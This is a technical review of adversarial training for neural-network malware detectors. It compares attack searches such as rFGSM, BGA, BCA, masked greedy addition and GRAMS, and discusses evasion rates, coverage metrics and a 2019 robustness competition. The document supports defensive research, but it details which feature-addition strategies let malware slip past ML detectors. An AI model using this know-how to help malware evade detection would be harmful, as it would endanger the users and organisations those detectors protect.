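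One of the paper's standard checks is that an attack with no limit on the size of its changes should eventually succeed on every sample, because it can turn an image into one of another class. This check needs care here because, under the addition-only rule, an attacker can't turn malware into an arbitrary benign program, and no number of additions helps against a monotone detector. An evasion rate below 100 percent therefore doesn't prove that the search is broken, but finding out whether it is still requires trying more steps and other starting points.

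### The data behind the comparison

Al-Dujaili and colleagues labelled their files with VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus programs on each file. They labelled a file benign if no program flagged it and malicious if more than half did. This reduces labelling errors but excludes every file between these two thresholds, and those files are likely to be the hardest to classify. For this reason, Arp and colleagues advise against removing files with uncertain labels from test data. Accuracy on all the files a detector scans in practice would probably be lower than 92 percent.

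The two classes also come from different places. A file list in the released code suggests that the benign programs came from CNET's download site, while the malware came from VirusShare. A network can then separate the classes by recognizing software typical of one site. Arp and colleagues demonstrated this with an established Android malware detector. It caught 96.4 percent of malware when the malicious apps came from Chinese app stores and the benign ones from Google Play, but 84.6 percent when both came from Google Play. In the mixed data, one of the five strongest signs of a benign app was the web address of Google Play. A Windows detector might similarly rely on imports common in the installers of consumer software, which an attacker could easily add.

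The code splits the files at random, so a network can train on newer malware than it is tested on. A random split can also place near-identical variants of the same malware in both the training and test sets. The test files in *EMBER2024*, by contrast, first appeared between one and twelve weeks after the newest training file.

Arp and colleagues examined 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten pitfalls of this kind and found at least three in each. All six networks in the 2018 experiment share the same data, so flaws in that data don't obviously favor one inner maximizer over another. But they make it less certain that the evasion rates, and the differences between them, would be similar on programs from other sources.

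## Coverage counts, loss curves and decision maps as signs of robustness

The evasion table required 30 attack runs on finished networks, and a stronger attack might still change the ranking. Developers would benefit from a sign of robustness they could check during training, using only the attack they train with. Al-Dujaili and colleagues proposed counting the different malware versions the network is trained on. In the paper by Huang and colleagues, the same four researchers then looked for signs in plots of the loss and the detector's decisions.

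### The blind-spot covering number

A blind spot is a region of the feature space where the training data had no examples, so the detector's boundary between benign and malicious is unreliable. Al-Dujaili and colleagues expect a search that visits more of the feasible set during training to leave fewer blind spots. They define the blind-spot covering number of a search procedure $\mathcal{A}$ as

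$$\mathcal{N}_{BS}(\mathcal{A}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y\,|S^*_{\mathcal{A}}(x)|}{|S(x)|}\right].$$

The numerator counts the different versions of $x$ that the search produces during training, and the denominator is the size of the feasible set. The label $y$ is 0 for benign programs, so only malware contributes to the average. A search that produced two of the four feasible versions of malware $[1,0,0]$ would cover half.

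At full scale, the covering number is practically zero for every method. Training makes 150 passes, so it can produce at most 150 versions of a sample, while the number of versions in a typical feasible set has thousands of digits. The average also depends almost entirely on the malware with the most imports, because each extra import halves the feasible set. One version of a program with 110 imports adds 1,024 times as much to the average as one version of a program with 100.

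Al-Dujaili and colleagues found that the exact number required too much computation, so they reported a simpler coverage ratio, the number of distinct malware vectors seen in training divided by the number seen in natural training. They counted the vectors with a Bloom filter, a compact array of bits in which each item switches on a few positions. An item whose positions are all already on is counted as a repeat. The filter can misclassify a new vector as a repeat but never the reverse, so its errors can only lower the count. ALFA-group's code allows one such error per million vectors. Training presents 1.7 million malware vectors, so the count is expected to miss about two.

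### About four versions per sample

The table sets the coverage ratios beside the evasion rates from the controlled comparison.

| Trained with | Coverage ratio | Mean evasion, five attacks | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural training | 1.0 | 88.1% | 99.7% |
| BCA | 1.0 | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| Masked greedy addition | 1.6 | 41.2% | 69.3% |
| dFGSM | 2.6 | 32.3% | 99.2% |
| BGA | 3.5 | 28.9% | 68.4% |
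| rFGSM | 4.0 | 12.1% | 35.0% |

A search that returned a new version at every pass would have a ratio of about 150 distinct versions per malware sample. Even rFGSM produced only about four, a tiny fraction of the feasible versions an attacker could use, so the robustness of the network trained with it must come from generalization.

Four is also surprisingly few for a method that rounds randomly. If just 20 features had ended near 0.30, nearly every pass would have produced a new combination. Perhaps most features ended at exactly 0 or 1, or the search often returned the original malware.

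BCA's ratio of 1.0 means it produced about one version per sample, which is consistent with a search that seldom changes the sample. A search that always returned the same modified version would also have this ratio, but that is unlikely while the network's weights are changing quickly. BCA can change some samples, since it helps malware evade the naturally trained network, but it may have left more of them unchanged as training went on.

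### Doubts about the counter

The released code may not count what the coverage ratio is supposed to measure. Before passing a vector to the Bloom filter, it converts the vector to text using the Python library NumPy. According to NumPy's documentation, arrays with more than 1,000 entries are shortened by default to the first three and last three, and ALFA-group's code does not change this setting. Two malware vectors with the same six outer entries therefore count as one, even if they differ in thousands of the other 22,755, so the counter can distinguish at most 64 binary vectors.

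The order of the features may reduce this number further for natural training. The code assigns numbers to imported functions in the order it finds them, and it goes through all the malware before the benign programs. If it found the last three functions only in benign programs, no original malware has them, and natural training can produce at most eight patterns. Counts of 8, 8, 13, 21, 28 and 32 would give all six published ratios after rounding. This is weak evidence, because much larger counts would also fit, and Al-Dujaili and colleagues may have used a different version of the code. But if they used this version, the ratio reflects how a search changes six particular imports, and a method that adds thousands of imports has a clear advantage.

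The ratio is also hard to interpret because of when the code saves the count. The training script, *framework.py*, updates the count after every batch but saves it only when the validation loss reaches a new low. The saved value therefore covers training only up to the last improvement, although Al-Dujaili and colleagues describe the ratio as covering all passes. This doesn't affect natural training, which presents all its vectors in the first pass. For the other methods, the ratio can hardly exceed the number of passes up to the last improvement. A ratio of 4.0 for the rFGSM-trained network would mean that the search found a new version of each vector at every pass if the network last improved in the fourth pass, but that it nearly always repeated itself if the network last improved in the hundredth.

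### Does coverage predict robustness?

Al-Dujaili and colleagues argue that higher coverage makes a model more robust, and cite the correlation between coverage ratios and evasion rates. Across the networks, mean evasion falls as the coverage ratio rises, apart from the tie between BCA and natural training. The correlation coefficient is −0.91.

For worst-case evasion, the correlation is −0.76, which is not significant at the 5 percent level because, with only six networks, a coefficient must exceed 0.81 in size. The main exception is dFGSM training, which has a much higher coverage ratio than masked greedy addition but a worst-case evasion rate 30 points higher.

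The match with mean evasion also depends on the choice of attacks. Without masked greedy addition, the dFGSM-trained network has a mean evasion rate of about 16 percent and the BGA-trained network 19 percent, which reverses their order. Much of the correlation could have a common cause, because searches that add many imports can produce many different vectors and also prepare a network for the three attacks that add many imports.

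Two extreme cases show that coverage need not reflect robustness. Adding random imports would produce a new vector at nearly every pass and bring the ratio close to 150, without any search for versions that fool the detector. Against a monotone detector, a perfect search would return the original malware every time and have a ratio of 1.0, even though no combination of additions could evade the detector.

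The location of the new vectors matters as well as their number. Al-Dujaili and colleagues acknowledge that the covering number doesn't account for where the vectors lie relative to benign programs, so it can't be used to predict the effect on false positives and false negatives. Location also matters for evasion, because training on versions with very many additions may do little to help a network detect versions with few.

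The evidence is better for the weaker claim that more adversarial examples can help when the attack stays the same. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) varied the share of Android malware available for modification during training from 10 to 100 percent. Deep networks often became more robust as the share increased. But this experiment varied how many samples the attack modified, while the coverage ratio compares different attacks by the variety of adversarial examples they produce.

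### Loss curves and histograms

Huang and colleagues examined the naturally trained network and the four trained with dFGSM, rFGSM, BGA and BCA. They left out masked greedy addition, both as a training method and as an attack. This is a serious gap because that attack was the strongest against three of the four hardened networks.

A loss progression plots the loss at each step of a search on one malware sample. Each of the four searches reached a high loss on the naturally trained network and a much lower loss on the network trained with that search. A low curve can mean either that the network is robust or that the search failed. For example, BCA's curve is low on the network trained with BCA, but other attacks easily evade that network. For the rounding methods, rounding may also erase an increase in loss shown on the curve.

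For the loss histograms, Huang and colleagues applied each attack to one malware sample and to 200 random points in its feasible set, then plotted how often each final loss occurred. The networks trained with dFGSM, rFGSM and BGA had losses close to 0 under every attack. The BCA-trained network had low losses only under BCA, so its weakness was visible only because the histograms included the other attacks.

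They did not expose the dFGSM-trained network's weakness against masked greedy addition, possibly because of the random starting points. If every feasible version is equally likely, nearly all 200 points for a program with 100 imports would have between 11,100 and 11,600 added imports. A network that has learned to flag very long import lists would detect them all, so the histogram would provide little evidence about versions with 49 or fewer additions.

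### Flat loss landscapes

A loss landscape is a plot of how the loss changes when someone alters the network's weights while the inputs stay the same. Huang and colleagues drew two random directions $\delta$ and $\eta$, scaled them to the size of the weights in each layer, and computed the average loss

$$f(\alpha,\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta+\alpha\delta+\beta\eta,\ x_i,\ y_i).$$

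$\alpha$ and $\beta$ each range from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.25, which gives 289 grid points. The trained network is at the center, and moving to even the nearest grid points changes each layer's weights by a quarter of their norm.

Earlier work on natural training had linked flat loss landscapes to good performance on new data, and Huang and colleagues asked whether the same holds for robustness. For each network, they made one landscape using only variants from the attack it was trained with and another using variants from all four attacks. The networks trained with rFGSM, BGA and dFGSM had flat, smooth landscapes in both cases. The BCA-trained network's landscape became chaotic when all four attacks were included.

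The evidence is less clear with BCA variants alone. The main text describes a small bump near the center and suggests it could be a warning, while a caption says the landscape is flat although the network is not robust. The caption's reading makes sense if BCA usually returned the original malware, because the landscape would then show little more than ordinary performance. Either way, the landscapes gave no way to rank the other three hardened networks, and the dFGSM-trained network looked as good as the rFGSM-trained one.

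The variants from the other attacks may also have been easier to detect than those in the evasion table. The visualization code's instructions, as reproduced in the Ecosyste.ms software index (*adv-malware-viz*), describe generating the variants with the naturally trained network, while Huang and colleagues' paper describes combining variants from the different networks' training. Either way, many of the variants were designed to fool a different network from the one in the plot, whereas the attacks in the evasion table used each network's own gradients.

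Smoothness with respect to the inputs is a separate property, and Bostani and colleagues tested it on Android detectors. They drew random vectors around training samples and scored roughness by how much the detector's predictions changed. Decision trees trained with a limit of 50 changed features had a roughness of 0.16 and a robust accuracy of 58.1 percent against one realistic attack. With a limit of 55, roughness fell slightly to 0.13, but robust accuracy fell to 18.8 percent. Neural networks were much rougher, at 0.82 to 0.84, yet had a robust accuracy of 55.7 to 58.6 percent. Bostani and colleagues conclude that smooth decision boundaries alone do not show robustness.

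### Maps of the decision regions

A self-organizing map arranges high-dimensional data on a flat grid so that similar vectors lie close together. Huang and colleagues trained maps of 50 by 50 cells on 1,000 samples of each type. They ran each cell's vector through the detector and colored the cell by the resulting probability of "benign". They then placed each malware sample, benign program and modified variant on the cell with the most similar vector.

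When the maps showed only variants from the attack used in training, about one variant lay near the decision boundary for the rFGSM-trained network, three for BGA and seven for dFGSM. For the BCA-trained network, some variants lay well inside benign regions. When the maps showed variants from all the attacks, the BCA-trained network's map looked much like the naturally trained network's. The more robust networks had smaller benign regions, and most variants lay in regions that those networks confidently labeled malicious. Huang and colleagues found that these maps were more closely associated with robustness than the loss landscapes were.

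The counts of one, three and seven are in the same order as mean evasion over five attacks, but they are very small. If eight variants were equally likely to lie near either of two boundaries, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur 7 percent of the time. The counts also come from separately trained maps, and several variants can share a cell and look like one.

Colors and distances on such a map are hard to interpret. A cell's vector can contain fractions, so its color may describe an input that no program can have. Two neighboring cells may differ by many imports, and a variant far from the boundary on the map may need only a few more additions to evade the detector. Smaller benign regions can also mean more false alarms, and the rFGSM-trained network has the highest false positive rate of the six.

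The BCA map is also puzzling because BCA evades its own network only 7.9 percent of the time, hardly more than unmodified malware does, so few of its variants should lie in benign regions. The variants may appear there because the colors describe cells instead of programs, or because the code generated the variants against the naturally trained network.

### Signs that need only the training attack

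Developers can compute the coverage ratio during training with almost no extra computation. They can also save the network after any pass and make loss curves, landscapes and decision maps using only the training attack. For BCA training, the ratio and the map would have suggested a problem, the loss curve would have suggested none, and the landscape would have been ambiguous. None of these signs would have shown how easily masked greedy addition evades the dFGSM-trained network.

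Developers need variants from the other attacks to make histograms that compare attacks, or landscapes and maps that combine them. With those variants, they can run the detector and measure the evasion rates directly. A landscape takes 289 such runs with altered weights, and for these networks it only separated BCA training from the other three methods. The evasion rates show that difference more clearly.

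Comparing which features attacks change can still help explain a result. Bostani and colleagues counted how often training and an attack changed each feature, and found that networks resisted attacks better when the two sets of frequently changed features overlapped. Such a comparison could show which imports the training attack rarely changes, but it requires running the other attack.

With only one attack, a low coverage ratio is more useful than a high one because it can reveal that the search is failing to change the malware. Developers could check this more directly by recording how often the search returns the original malware and how many imports it adds. Unlike the coverage ratio, these figures would distinguish a search that always returns the original from one that always returns the same modified version.

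## Independent tests on Android data and in an open competition

Most of the comparisons so far come from one research group and one collection of Windows files. Other researchers have since run the same searches on Android apps, and an open competition in 2019 was based on the Windows data. The Android tests mostly use the searches to attack trained detectors. The competition also tested a new search as an inner maximizer.

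### Two Android detectors

Podschwadt and Takabi compared twelve attacks on two undefended neural networks. One used Drebin, a public dataset with 5,560 malicious Android apps and more than 120,000 benign ones. The full vectors of about 550,000 features caused memory problems, so they kept only the 500 features most strongly associated with the label. The other used 398 apps, half of them malicious, described by 330 permission-based features. They also trained a detector on the permissions data with dFGSM as the inner maximizer.

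The table gives the evasion rates, in percent, for the most relevant attacks. Greedy removal deletes the features most typical of malware one at a time, which breaks the addition-only rule. MalGAN trains a neural network to produce modified malware that evades a detector.

| Attack | Drebin, undefended | Permissions, undefended | Permissions, trained with dFGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 11.7 | 2.7 |
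| dFGSM | 15.0 | 100.0 | 7.8 |
| rFGSM | 15.0 | 100.0 | 7.8 |
| BGA | 5.6 | 11.7 | 3.9 |
| BCA | 12.7 | 13.7 | 3.9 |
| Masked greedy addition | 32.8 | 100.0 | 27.5 |
| Greedy removal | 25.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MalGAN | 0.0 | 77.1 | 62.5 |

No attack did very well on the 500-feature Drebin detector. Masked greedy addition was the strongest, with more than twice the evasion rate of the rounding methods, although it could change at most 25 features. Podschwadt and Takabi suggest that feature selection left the attacks with fewer features to change. Results from other Drebin detectors support this. In *MalPurifier* (2023), rFGSM, BCA and masked greedy addition each reduced an undefended network's accuracy on malware to zero.

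On the permissions data, training with dFGSM cut the evasion rate of both rounding attacks from 100 to 7.8 percent and that of masked greedy addition from 100 to 27.5 percent. In the 2018 experiment, masked greedy addition still evaded the dFGSM-trained network 99.2 percent of the time. The Android attack had fewer features to choose from and a limit of 25 changes instead of 49, which may explain part of the difference.

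The training gave no protection against greedy removal, which is unsurprising because dFGSM never removes features from the malware used in training. MalGAN's success is more informative because MalGAN, like dFGSM, only adds features. Its changes were also large, averaging 164 of the 330 features when it attacked the undefended detector. Training on dFGSM's large additions evidently doesn't prepare a detector for all other kinds of large additions.

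Podschwadt and Takabi trained only with dFGSM, so their tests compare the four methods as attacks but can't show which one trains the most robust detector.

### Fifty-one malware samples

The permissions results come from a small test set, a quarter of 398 apps, about half of them malicious. Most of the percentages match whole numbers of apps out of 51. For example, 7.8 percent is 4 apps and 27.5 percent is 14. MalGAN's rates match counts out of 48.

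Small gaps in these columns mean little because the test used only about 50 malware samples. Against the undefended detector, BCA's miss rate of 13.7 percent is 7 apps and the 11.7 percent for unmodified malware is 6, a difference of one app. Against the dFGSM-trained detector, the rounding attacks beat BGA and BCA by two apps. Podschwadt and Takabi also give two different miss rates for the undefended detector on unmodified malware, 4 percent in one table and 12 percent in others, which is a difference of four apps.

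The ten-app gap between masked greedy addition and the rounding attacks is more convincing, because a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance even if the two attacks succeeded on entirely different apps. But the size of the effect is still uncertain. With 14 successes out of 51, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 17 to 41 percent.

The Drebin test set has about 1,390 malicious apps, so most of these rates have a standard error of about one point. Masked greedy addition's lead on this set is too large to be sampling error, but BCA's deficit of 2.3 points against the rounding methods is less certain.

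### Why BGA fails on small feature sets

BGA helped 99.7 percent of malware evade the naturally trained Windows detector in 2018, but it did not increase evasion against either of these undefended detectors. Android data alone can't explain the difference. In *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) tested BGA on an undefended Drebin network with 10,000 features, and it reduced the network's accuracy on 800 malware samples to zero.

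A likely reason is the number of features, which affects BGA's threshold, the root-mean-square of all the derivatives. Suppose a detector has 50 features that strongly indicate malware, with derivatives of size 10, and 450 that weakly indicate a benign app, with derivatives of size 1. The threshold is

$$\sqrt{\frac{50\cdot 10^2 + 450\cdot 1^2}{500}} = 3.3.$$

No weak feature reaches BGA's threshold, so BGA adds nothing. The rounding methods and masked greedy addition need only positive derivatives, so they add the absent weak features. This matches the permissions data, where the rounding methods and greedy addition always succeed and BGA never helps.

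Adding 9,500 more features that the detector ignores lowers the threshold to 0.74, because their derivatives are zero. BGA then adds all the absent weak features in its first step. It goes from useless to highly effective, even though the detector's decisions haven't changed. Selecting the 500 most informative features removes the kind of uninformative features that lower BGA's threshold.

This explanation is an inference from BGA's definition, and differences in code could also contribute. Running the same BGA code on Drebin with 500, 2,000 and 10,000 features would test it. If it is right, developers who use BGA for training should check how many features it changes, especially after reducing the feature set.

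### BCA without the stall

In the same Android studies, masked greedy addition evaded the undefended detector every time on the permissions data, with an average of 13.6 additions. So there were plenty of useful additions, but BCA got only one more app past the detector than no attack did. Both methods rank absent features in the same order, so the difference must again come from how they treat present features.

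BCA may have stalled on features that the malware already had, or it may have undone its own changes. Podschwadt and Takabi describe it as changing the bit with the largest partial derivative, without the factor that reverses the sign for present features. Code written that way could add the most useful feature and then remove it at the next step because its derivative is still the largest.

The version that Li and colleagues describe only changes features from 0 to 1, so it can do neither. It performs almost exactly like masked greedy addition, as expected if present features are what limits BCA. The table gives the percentage accuracy on attacked malware when the attacker has full knowledge of the detector.

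| Detector | BCA, additions only | Masked greedy addition |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Trained on small changes to all samples | 16.63 | 16.63 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 35.38 | 35.50 |
| Adversarial training | 61.13 | 60.75 |
| Adversarial training and autoencoder | 81.50 | 81.13 |
| Ensemble of five such networks | 91.75 | 91.75 |

The two attacks' results never differ by more than 3 of the 800 samples. In the 2018 experiment, by contrast, BCA did much worse than masked greedy addition against the naturally trained detector. *MalPurifier* also reports close results on Drebin, where an adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 42.2 percent under BCA and 41.9 percent under masked greedy addition.

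The results also repeat a pattern from the Windows data. Li and colleagues' adversarially trained network was trained on examples from a multi-step gradient search that can change many features. It kept 97 percent accuracy against BGA but only about 61 percent against the two attacks that change one feature at a time. They too attribute the lower accuracy to how few features these attacks change, since the training search rarely produces such small changes.

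All these figures count feature vectors instead of working apps. Li and colleagues rebuilt 10 malicious apps after a gradient attack that could also remove features, and ran them in an Android emulator. Five didn't run, but two of those hadn't run before the attack either. Three of the eight apps that originally worked no longer did, so the evasion rate of real malware could be well below that of the vectors.

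### GRAMS changes many bits at once

Verwer and colleagues designed GRAMS, short for greedy random accelerated multi-bit search, to adjust the number of changes as it goes, whereas BCA always makes one change per step and BGA may make thousands or none. It works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current vector, and set it to zero for every feature of the original malware.
2. Change the $k$ features with the largest absolute derivatives. The initial value of $k$ is 8.
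3. If the loss rises, keep the changes and double $k$. Otherwise, discard them and halve $k$.
4. Stop when changing a single feature no longer raises the loss.

After five successes in a row, GRAMS has made 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 = 248 changes. BCA would need 248 steps to make as many. When GRAMS overshoots, it halves $k$ to return to smaller groups of changes that still raise the loss. It has no fixed number of steps.

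The mask prevents the stall that occurred with BCA. In the earlier four-feature example, GRAMS ignores the original import that blocked BCA. It starts with $k = 2$ because the example is so small, adds the two useful features together, and reaches the best feasible version in one step.

Ranking by absolute size can waste some of the $k$ places, however. An absent import that strongly indicates malware has a large negative derivative, so it can take a place even though adding it would lower the loss. The published pseudocode moves each chosen entry in the direction of its derivative's sign, which would take this one from 0 to −1, so an implementation has to return it to 0. If such imports fill all eight places at the start, the search stops without changing anything, even if useful additions rank lower. Ranking by the estimated gain from a flip, as BCA does, would avoid this.

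For speed, GRAMS processes eight programs at once with a single value of $k$. When one program succeeds, $k$ doubles for all eight, although the others may need smaller steps. GRAMS saves the best version of each program separately, which limits the harm.

The basic search, called topk, isn't random. Verwer and colleagues also built two variants that try to escape from local peaks in the loss:

- **topk+** runs topk until it stops, then multiplies each derivative by a random number and changes between 1 and 20 of the highest-ranked features. It repeats these jumps until ten in a row bring no improvement, then runs topk again.
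- **topkr** runs topk from the original malware and then from ten other starting points, and returns the best result.

The random start in the 2018 code adds about half of all absent imports, and Verwer and colleagues found that purely random starting points gave poor results. For topkr, they instead added each import with a probability equal to its frequency among benign programs, so the starting points contain common benign imports and few rare ones. They generated 20,000 such vectors and kept the 3,800 that at least three of five adversarially trained detectors labelled benign.

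Such starts can also reveal combinations of features that a gradient misses. In the earlier example, where two features help only when both are present, topkr will often start with both if both are common in benign programs.

### GRAMS against rFGSM and BGA

Verwer and colleagues trained a detector on the Windows data with each GRAMS variant, with rFGSM and with BGA, then attacked each detector with full knowledge of its weights. The table shows the evasion rates in percent.

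| Trained with | No attack | rFGSM | topk | topk+ | topkr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rFGSM | 7.2 | 8.0 | 42.4 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| BGA | 6.3 | 19.9 | 53.8 | 62.9 | 90.8 |
| topk | 5.3 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 22.2 |
| topk+ | 8.1 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| topkr | 16.3 | 16.4 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.2 |

The topk+ attack gets 63.6 percent of malware past the rFGSM-trained detector, although rFGSM itself raises that detector's evasion rate by less than one percentage point. The highest evasion rate against any GRAMS-trained detector is 22.2 percent. This is the clearest evidence so far that searching over binary values can train a more robust detector than random rounding does.

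The comparison still favors GRAMS, because three of the four attacks are GRAMS variants and each GRAMS detector was trained against one of them. The comparison also includes only one detector per method. Verwer and colleagues trained for 50 passes with every method except topkr, which completed 30.

The topkr-trained detector misses 16.3 percent of unmodified malware, which suggests that it labels more programs benign. If the test set is half malware, the published F1 scores imply that it raises false alarms on about 4 percent of benign files, compared with 8 to 12 percent for the other four detectors. Even with fewer false alarms, it catches far more modified malware than the rFGSM-trained detector. Its F1 score under its worst attack is 0.878, the highest of the five, compared with 0.863 for the topk+ detector and 0.502 for the rFGSM-trained one.

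### The 2019 competition

ALFA-group's *Robust Malware Detection Challenge* was part of a workshop at KDD 2019, a data-mining conference. Entrants in the defense track submitted trained neural networks, and entrants in the attack track submitted modified versions of 3,800 malware vectors. The attackers could add any number of imports but could make no other changes. ALFA-group gave everyone its training code, which included the 2018 searches. Neither side saw the other's work before the evaluation.

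The competition again used Windows programs with 22,761 import features, and two of the 2018 researchers organized it. It therefore tested the methods independently, but the data were hardly independent.

Verwer and colleagues entered topkr as an attack and a detector trained with topk+ as a defense. They describe three of the other defenses only briefly: AME-AT, a mixture of expert networks, and NNNN and NNWC, which are monotone because they have no negative weights. A fifth defense, RC, chose at random among GRAMS variants, rFGSM and BGA.

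The next table gives evasion rates in percent, the lowest F1 score under any attack, and the false positive rate inferred from the F1 scores. The organizers ran masked greedy addition with full knowledge of each detector. Attackers who had not seen the detectors submitted GRAMS and ENA, which is based on the elastic net method.

| Defense | No attack | Masked greedy addition | GRAMS | ENA | Lowest F1 | False positives |
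|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AME-AT | 5.8 | 6.3 | 44.3 | 29.6 | 0.670 | 11 |
| RC | 6.8 | 8.5 | 27.2 | 6.2 | 0.797 | 10 |
| GRAMS | 8.0 | 9.7 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 0.895 | 11 |
| NNWC | 10.8 | 10.8 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 0.880 | 14 |
| NNNN | 5.4 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.883 | 20 |

GRAMS won the attack track and had the highest worst-case F1 score in the defense track. The organizers also declared NNNN a winner of the defense track because of its resistance to evasion. TU Delft's *Victory at the Robust Malware Detection Challenge* says the GRAMS team won both tracks but doesn't mention the tie with NNNN.

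The GRAMS defense does well against attacks from outside its family. Masked greedy addition raises its evasion rate by only 1.7 points, rFGSM by 1.0 and BGA by 0.1. No detector in the 2018 experiment resisted all of these attacks this well.

NNNN flags about one benign file in five, but Verwer and colleagues would still consider it for practical use because it offers a guarantee that GRAMS can't. The false-positive rate can be much lower on other data. In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, Kouzemtchenko (2018) applied the same constraint to a Drebin network. Masked greedy addition succeeded 96.7 percent of the time against the unconstrained network and never against the constrained one. Both networks missed 6.29 percent of unmodified malware, and the constraint raised false positives from 0.21 to only 0.75 percent.

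### A correction for the rFGSM baseline

The organizers also tested a detector trained with rFGSM, but its published evasion rates appear to be wrong. They are identical to AME-AT's in every column where both detectors were tested against GRAMS or a 2018 attack, even though the two detectors' F1 scores differ widely.

The F1 scores make it possible to estimate the correct rates. If the test set is half malware, $e$ is the evasion rate and $f$ is the false positive rate, then

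$$F_1 = \frac{2(1-e)}{2(1-e)+e+f}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = 1-\frac{F_1(1+f)}{2-F_1}.$$

Two submitted attacks never evaded the rFGSM-trained detector. Its F1 score under those attacks was 0.948, which gives $f = 0.11$. For the five submitted defenses, the same calculation reproduces the published evasion rates almost exactly.

| Attack on the rFGSM-trained detector | F1 | Published evasion rate | Implied evasion rate |
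|---|---|---|---|
| BGA | 0.892 | 5.8% | 11% |
| Masked greedy addition | 0.604 | 6.3% | 52% |
| GRAMS | 0.519 | 44.3% | 61% |

The corrected rate is 52 percent, higher than the 35.0 percent in the 2018 experiment, whereas the published table misleadingly suggests that rFGSM training almost completely solves the problem of masked greedy addition. The difference between the 2018 rate and the corrected rate may reflect different training settings, or the result may vary that much from one rFGSM-trained detector to another.

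### Attacks on detectors they have not seen

Two attacks in the competition used generative adversarial networks, as MalGAN does. One got 94 percent of malware past an undefended detector and the other got 100 percent, but neither got any past a defended one. Verwer and colleagues suggest that such attacks may produce anomalous feature vectors, such as one with every import present, and that any kind of adversarial training teaches a detector to flag these.

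Even GRAMS often made malware easier to detect. Malware it modified evaded the GRAMS defense 4.7 percent of the time, compared with 8.0 percent for unmodified malware. When Verwer and colleagues attacked a topk+ detector whose weights they knew, topkr reached 16.0 percent. They attribute the drop to the unknown target and the longer training of the submitted detector. An entrant could have won by submitting the malware unchanged if the ranking had depended on each attack's lowest evasion rate.

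Verwer and colleagues' conclusion that attacks seem not to transfer between different defenses is too strong for their data. Four attacks and five defenses make 20 pairs, but eight involve NNNN or NNWC, which malware can't evade by adding features, and six more involve the two generative attacks. The remaining six pairs are GRAMS and ENA against AME-AT, RC and the GRAMS defense. In three of these six, the attack raised the evasion rate well above that of unmodified malware, to as much as 44.3 percent.

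In tests on Android data, Li and colleagues computed attacks against an undefended substitute network and tried them on other detectors. BGA and BCA reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 0.25 percent, but an adversarially trained network still caught every sample. When BCA was computed with full knowledge of the adversarially trained network, it reduced that network's accuracy to 61 percent. An attack computed against an undefended detector can therefore be a poor test of an adversarially trained one, even if it transfers well to another undefended detector.

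GRAMS also did much better against AME-AT without access to it than the 2018 attacks did with full access. This may be a sign of gradient masking, in which a defense makes the gradient useless for finding attacks but leaves the weaknesses in place. Kouzemtchenko found a clear case on Drebin. A network trained by distillation, which uses another network's probabilities as labels, looked resistant to masked greedy addition, but modified malware computed against an ordinary network evaded it 95.3 percent of the time. Resistance to attacks that use a detector's own gradients is therefore not enough to show that the detector is robust, and developers should also try attacks computed on other networks.

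### Few entries and lenient rules

Verwer and colleagues count nine participating teams, but the results cover only four attacks and five defenses. The GRAMS team produced one attack and one defense, and probably also RC, which used the team's search. The final ranking is therefore weak evidence of what other skilled teams could have achieved.

Even a small competition can expose a weak defense, because one successful attack is enough. GRAMS and ENA exposed AME-AT, which had looked almost perfect against the 2018 attacks. RC was trained on a mixture of inner maximizers that included GRAMS, yet GRAMS still got 27.2 percent of malware past it. This casts doubt on Podschwadt and Takabi's suggestion that mixing several inner maximizers would be enough. The robustness of the GRAMS defense is harder to establish, because only four attacks failed against it, one of them by its own designers, and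 many others remain untried.

The scoring was also weak because it set no limit on false positives or the number of added imports. ELLIS's *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, held at the IEEE SaTML conference in 2025, was stricter on both. According to *DeepTrust* (2025), a detector first had to keep its false positive rate at or below 1 percent. The organizers then measured how much malware it caught after 0, 25, 50 and 100 feature changes, and the result at 100 decided the winner. The five defenses of 2019 had false positive rates of 10 to 20 percent, so to meet that limit they would all have needed a much higher threshold for reporting malware and would have missed more of it.

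## Later attacks on detectors trained with randomized rounding

Since 2018, rFGSM training has become a standard baseline in Android malware research. Li and colleagues compared *PAD*, their 2023 defense, with it because it had produced a more robust detector in the 2018 experiment than training with BGA, BCA or masked greedy addition. Attacks on it have grown much stronger, and the latest gets 99.45 percent of malware past an rFGSM-trained detector.

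### A slightly different method under the same name

Li and Li tested the method in 2020 on Drebin, a collection of about 5,600 malicious and 42,333 benign Android apps, and on a set of 15,467 malicious and 91,295 benign Android apps from the Androzoo archive, all dated to the second half of 2017. Li and colleagues used Drebin and Malscan, which has 11,583 malicious and 11,613 benign apps from 2011 to 2018. Both studies kept the 10,000 most frequent features and used networks with two hidden layers of 160 or 200 neurons.

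Their rFGSM training differs slightly from the 2018 method because its search can also remove some features. An attacker can hide some function calls, as on Windows, but can't remove an app's permissions. The detectors in both studies were therefore trained against removals as well as additions, so an attack that removes features stays within their threat model.

The training objective also differs. Al-Dujaili and colleagues replace the original malware with the modified malware, whereas the Android studies add the loss on the modified malware to the ordinary loss. The Android detectors therefore still train on the original samples, which should help them detect unmodified malware but gives the worst case less weight.

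### Attacks that only add features

The table shows evasion rates against the rFGSM-trained detectors, in percent. BGA, BCA and masked greedy addition only added features here, and the last two could add at most 100. The 2020 rFGSM attack could also remove features.

| Data | No attack | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | Masked greedy addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, 2020 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 39.3 | 41.5 |
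| Androzoo, 2020 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 61.0 | 61.0 |
| Drebin, 2023 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 52.3 | 52.0 |
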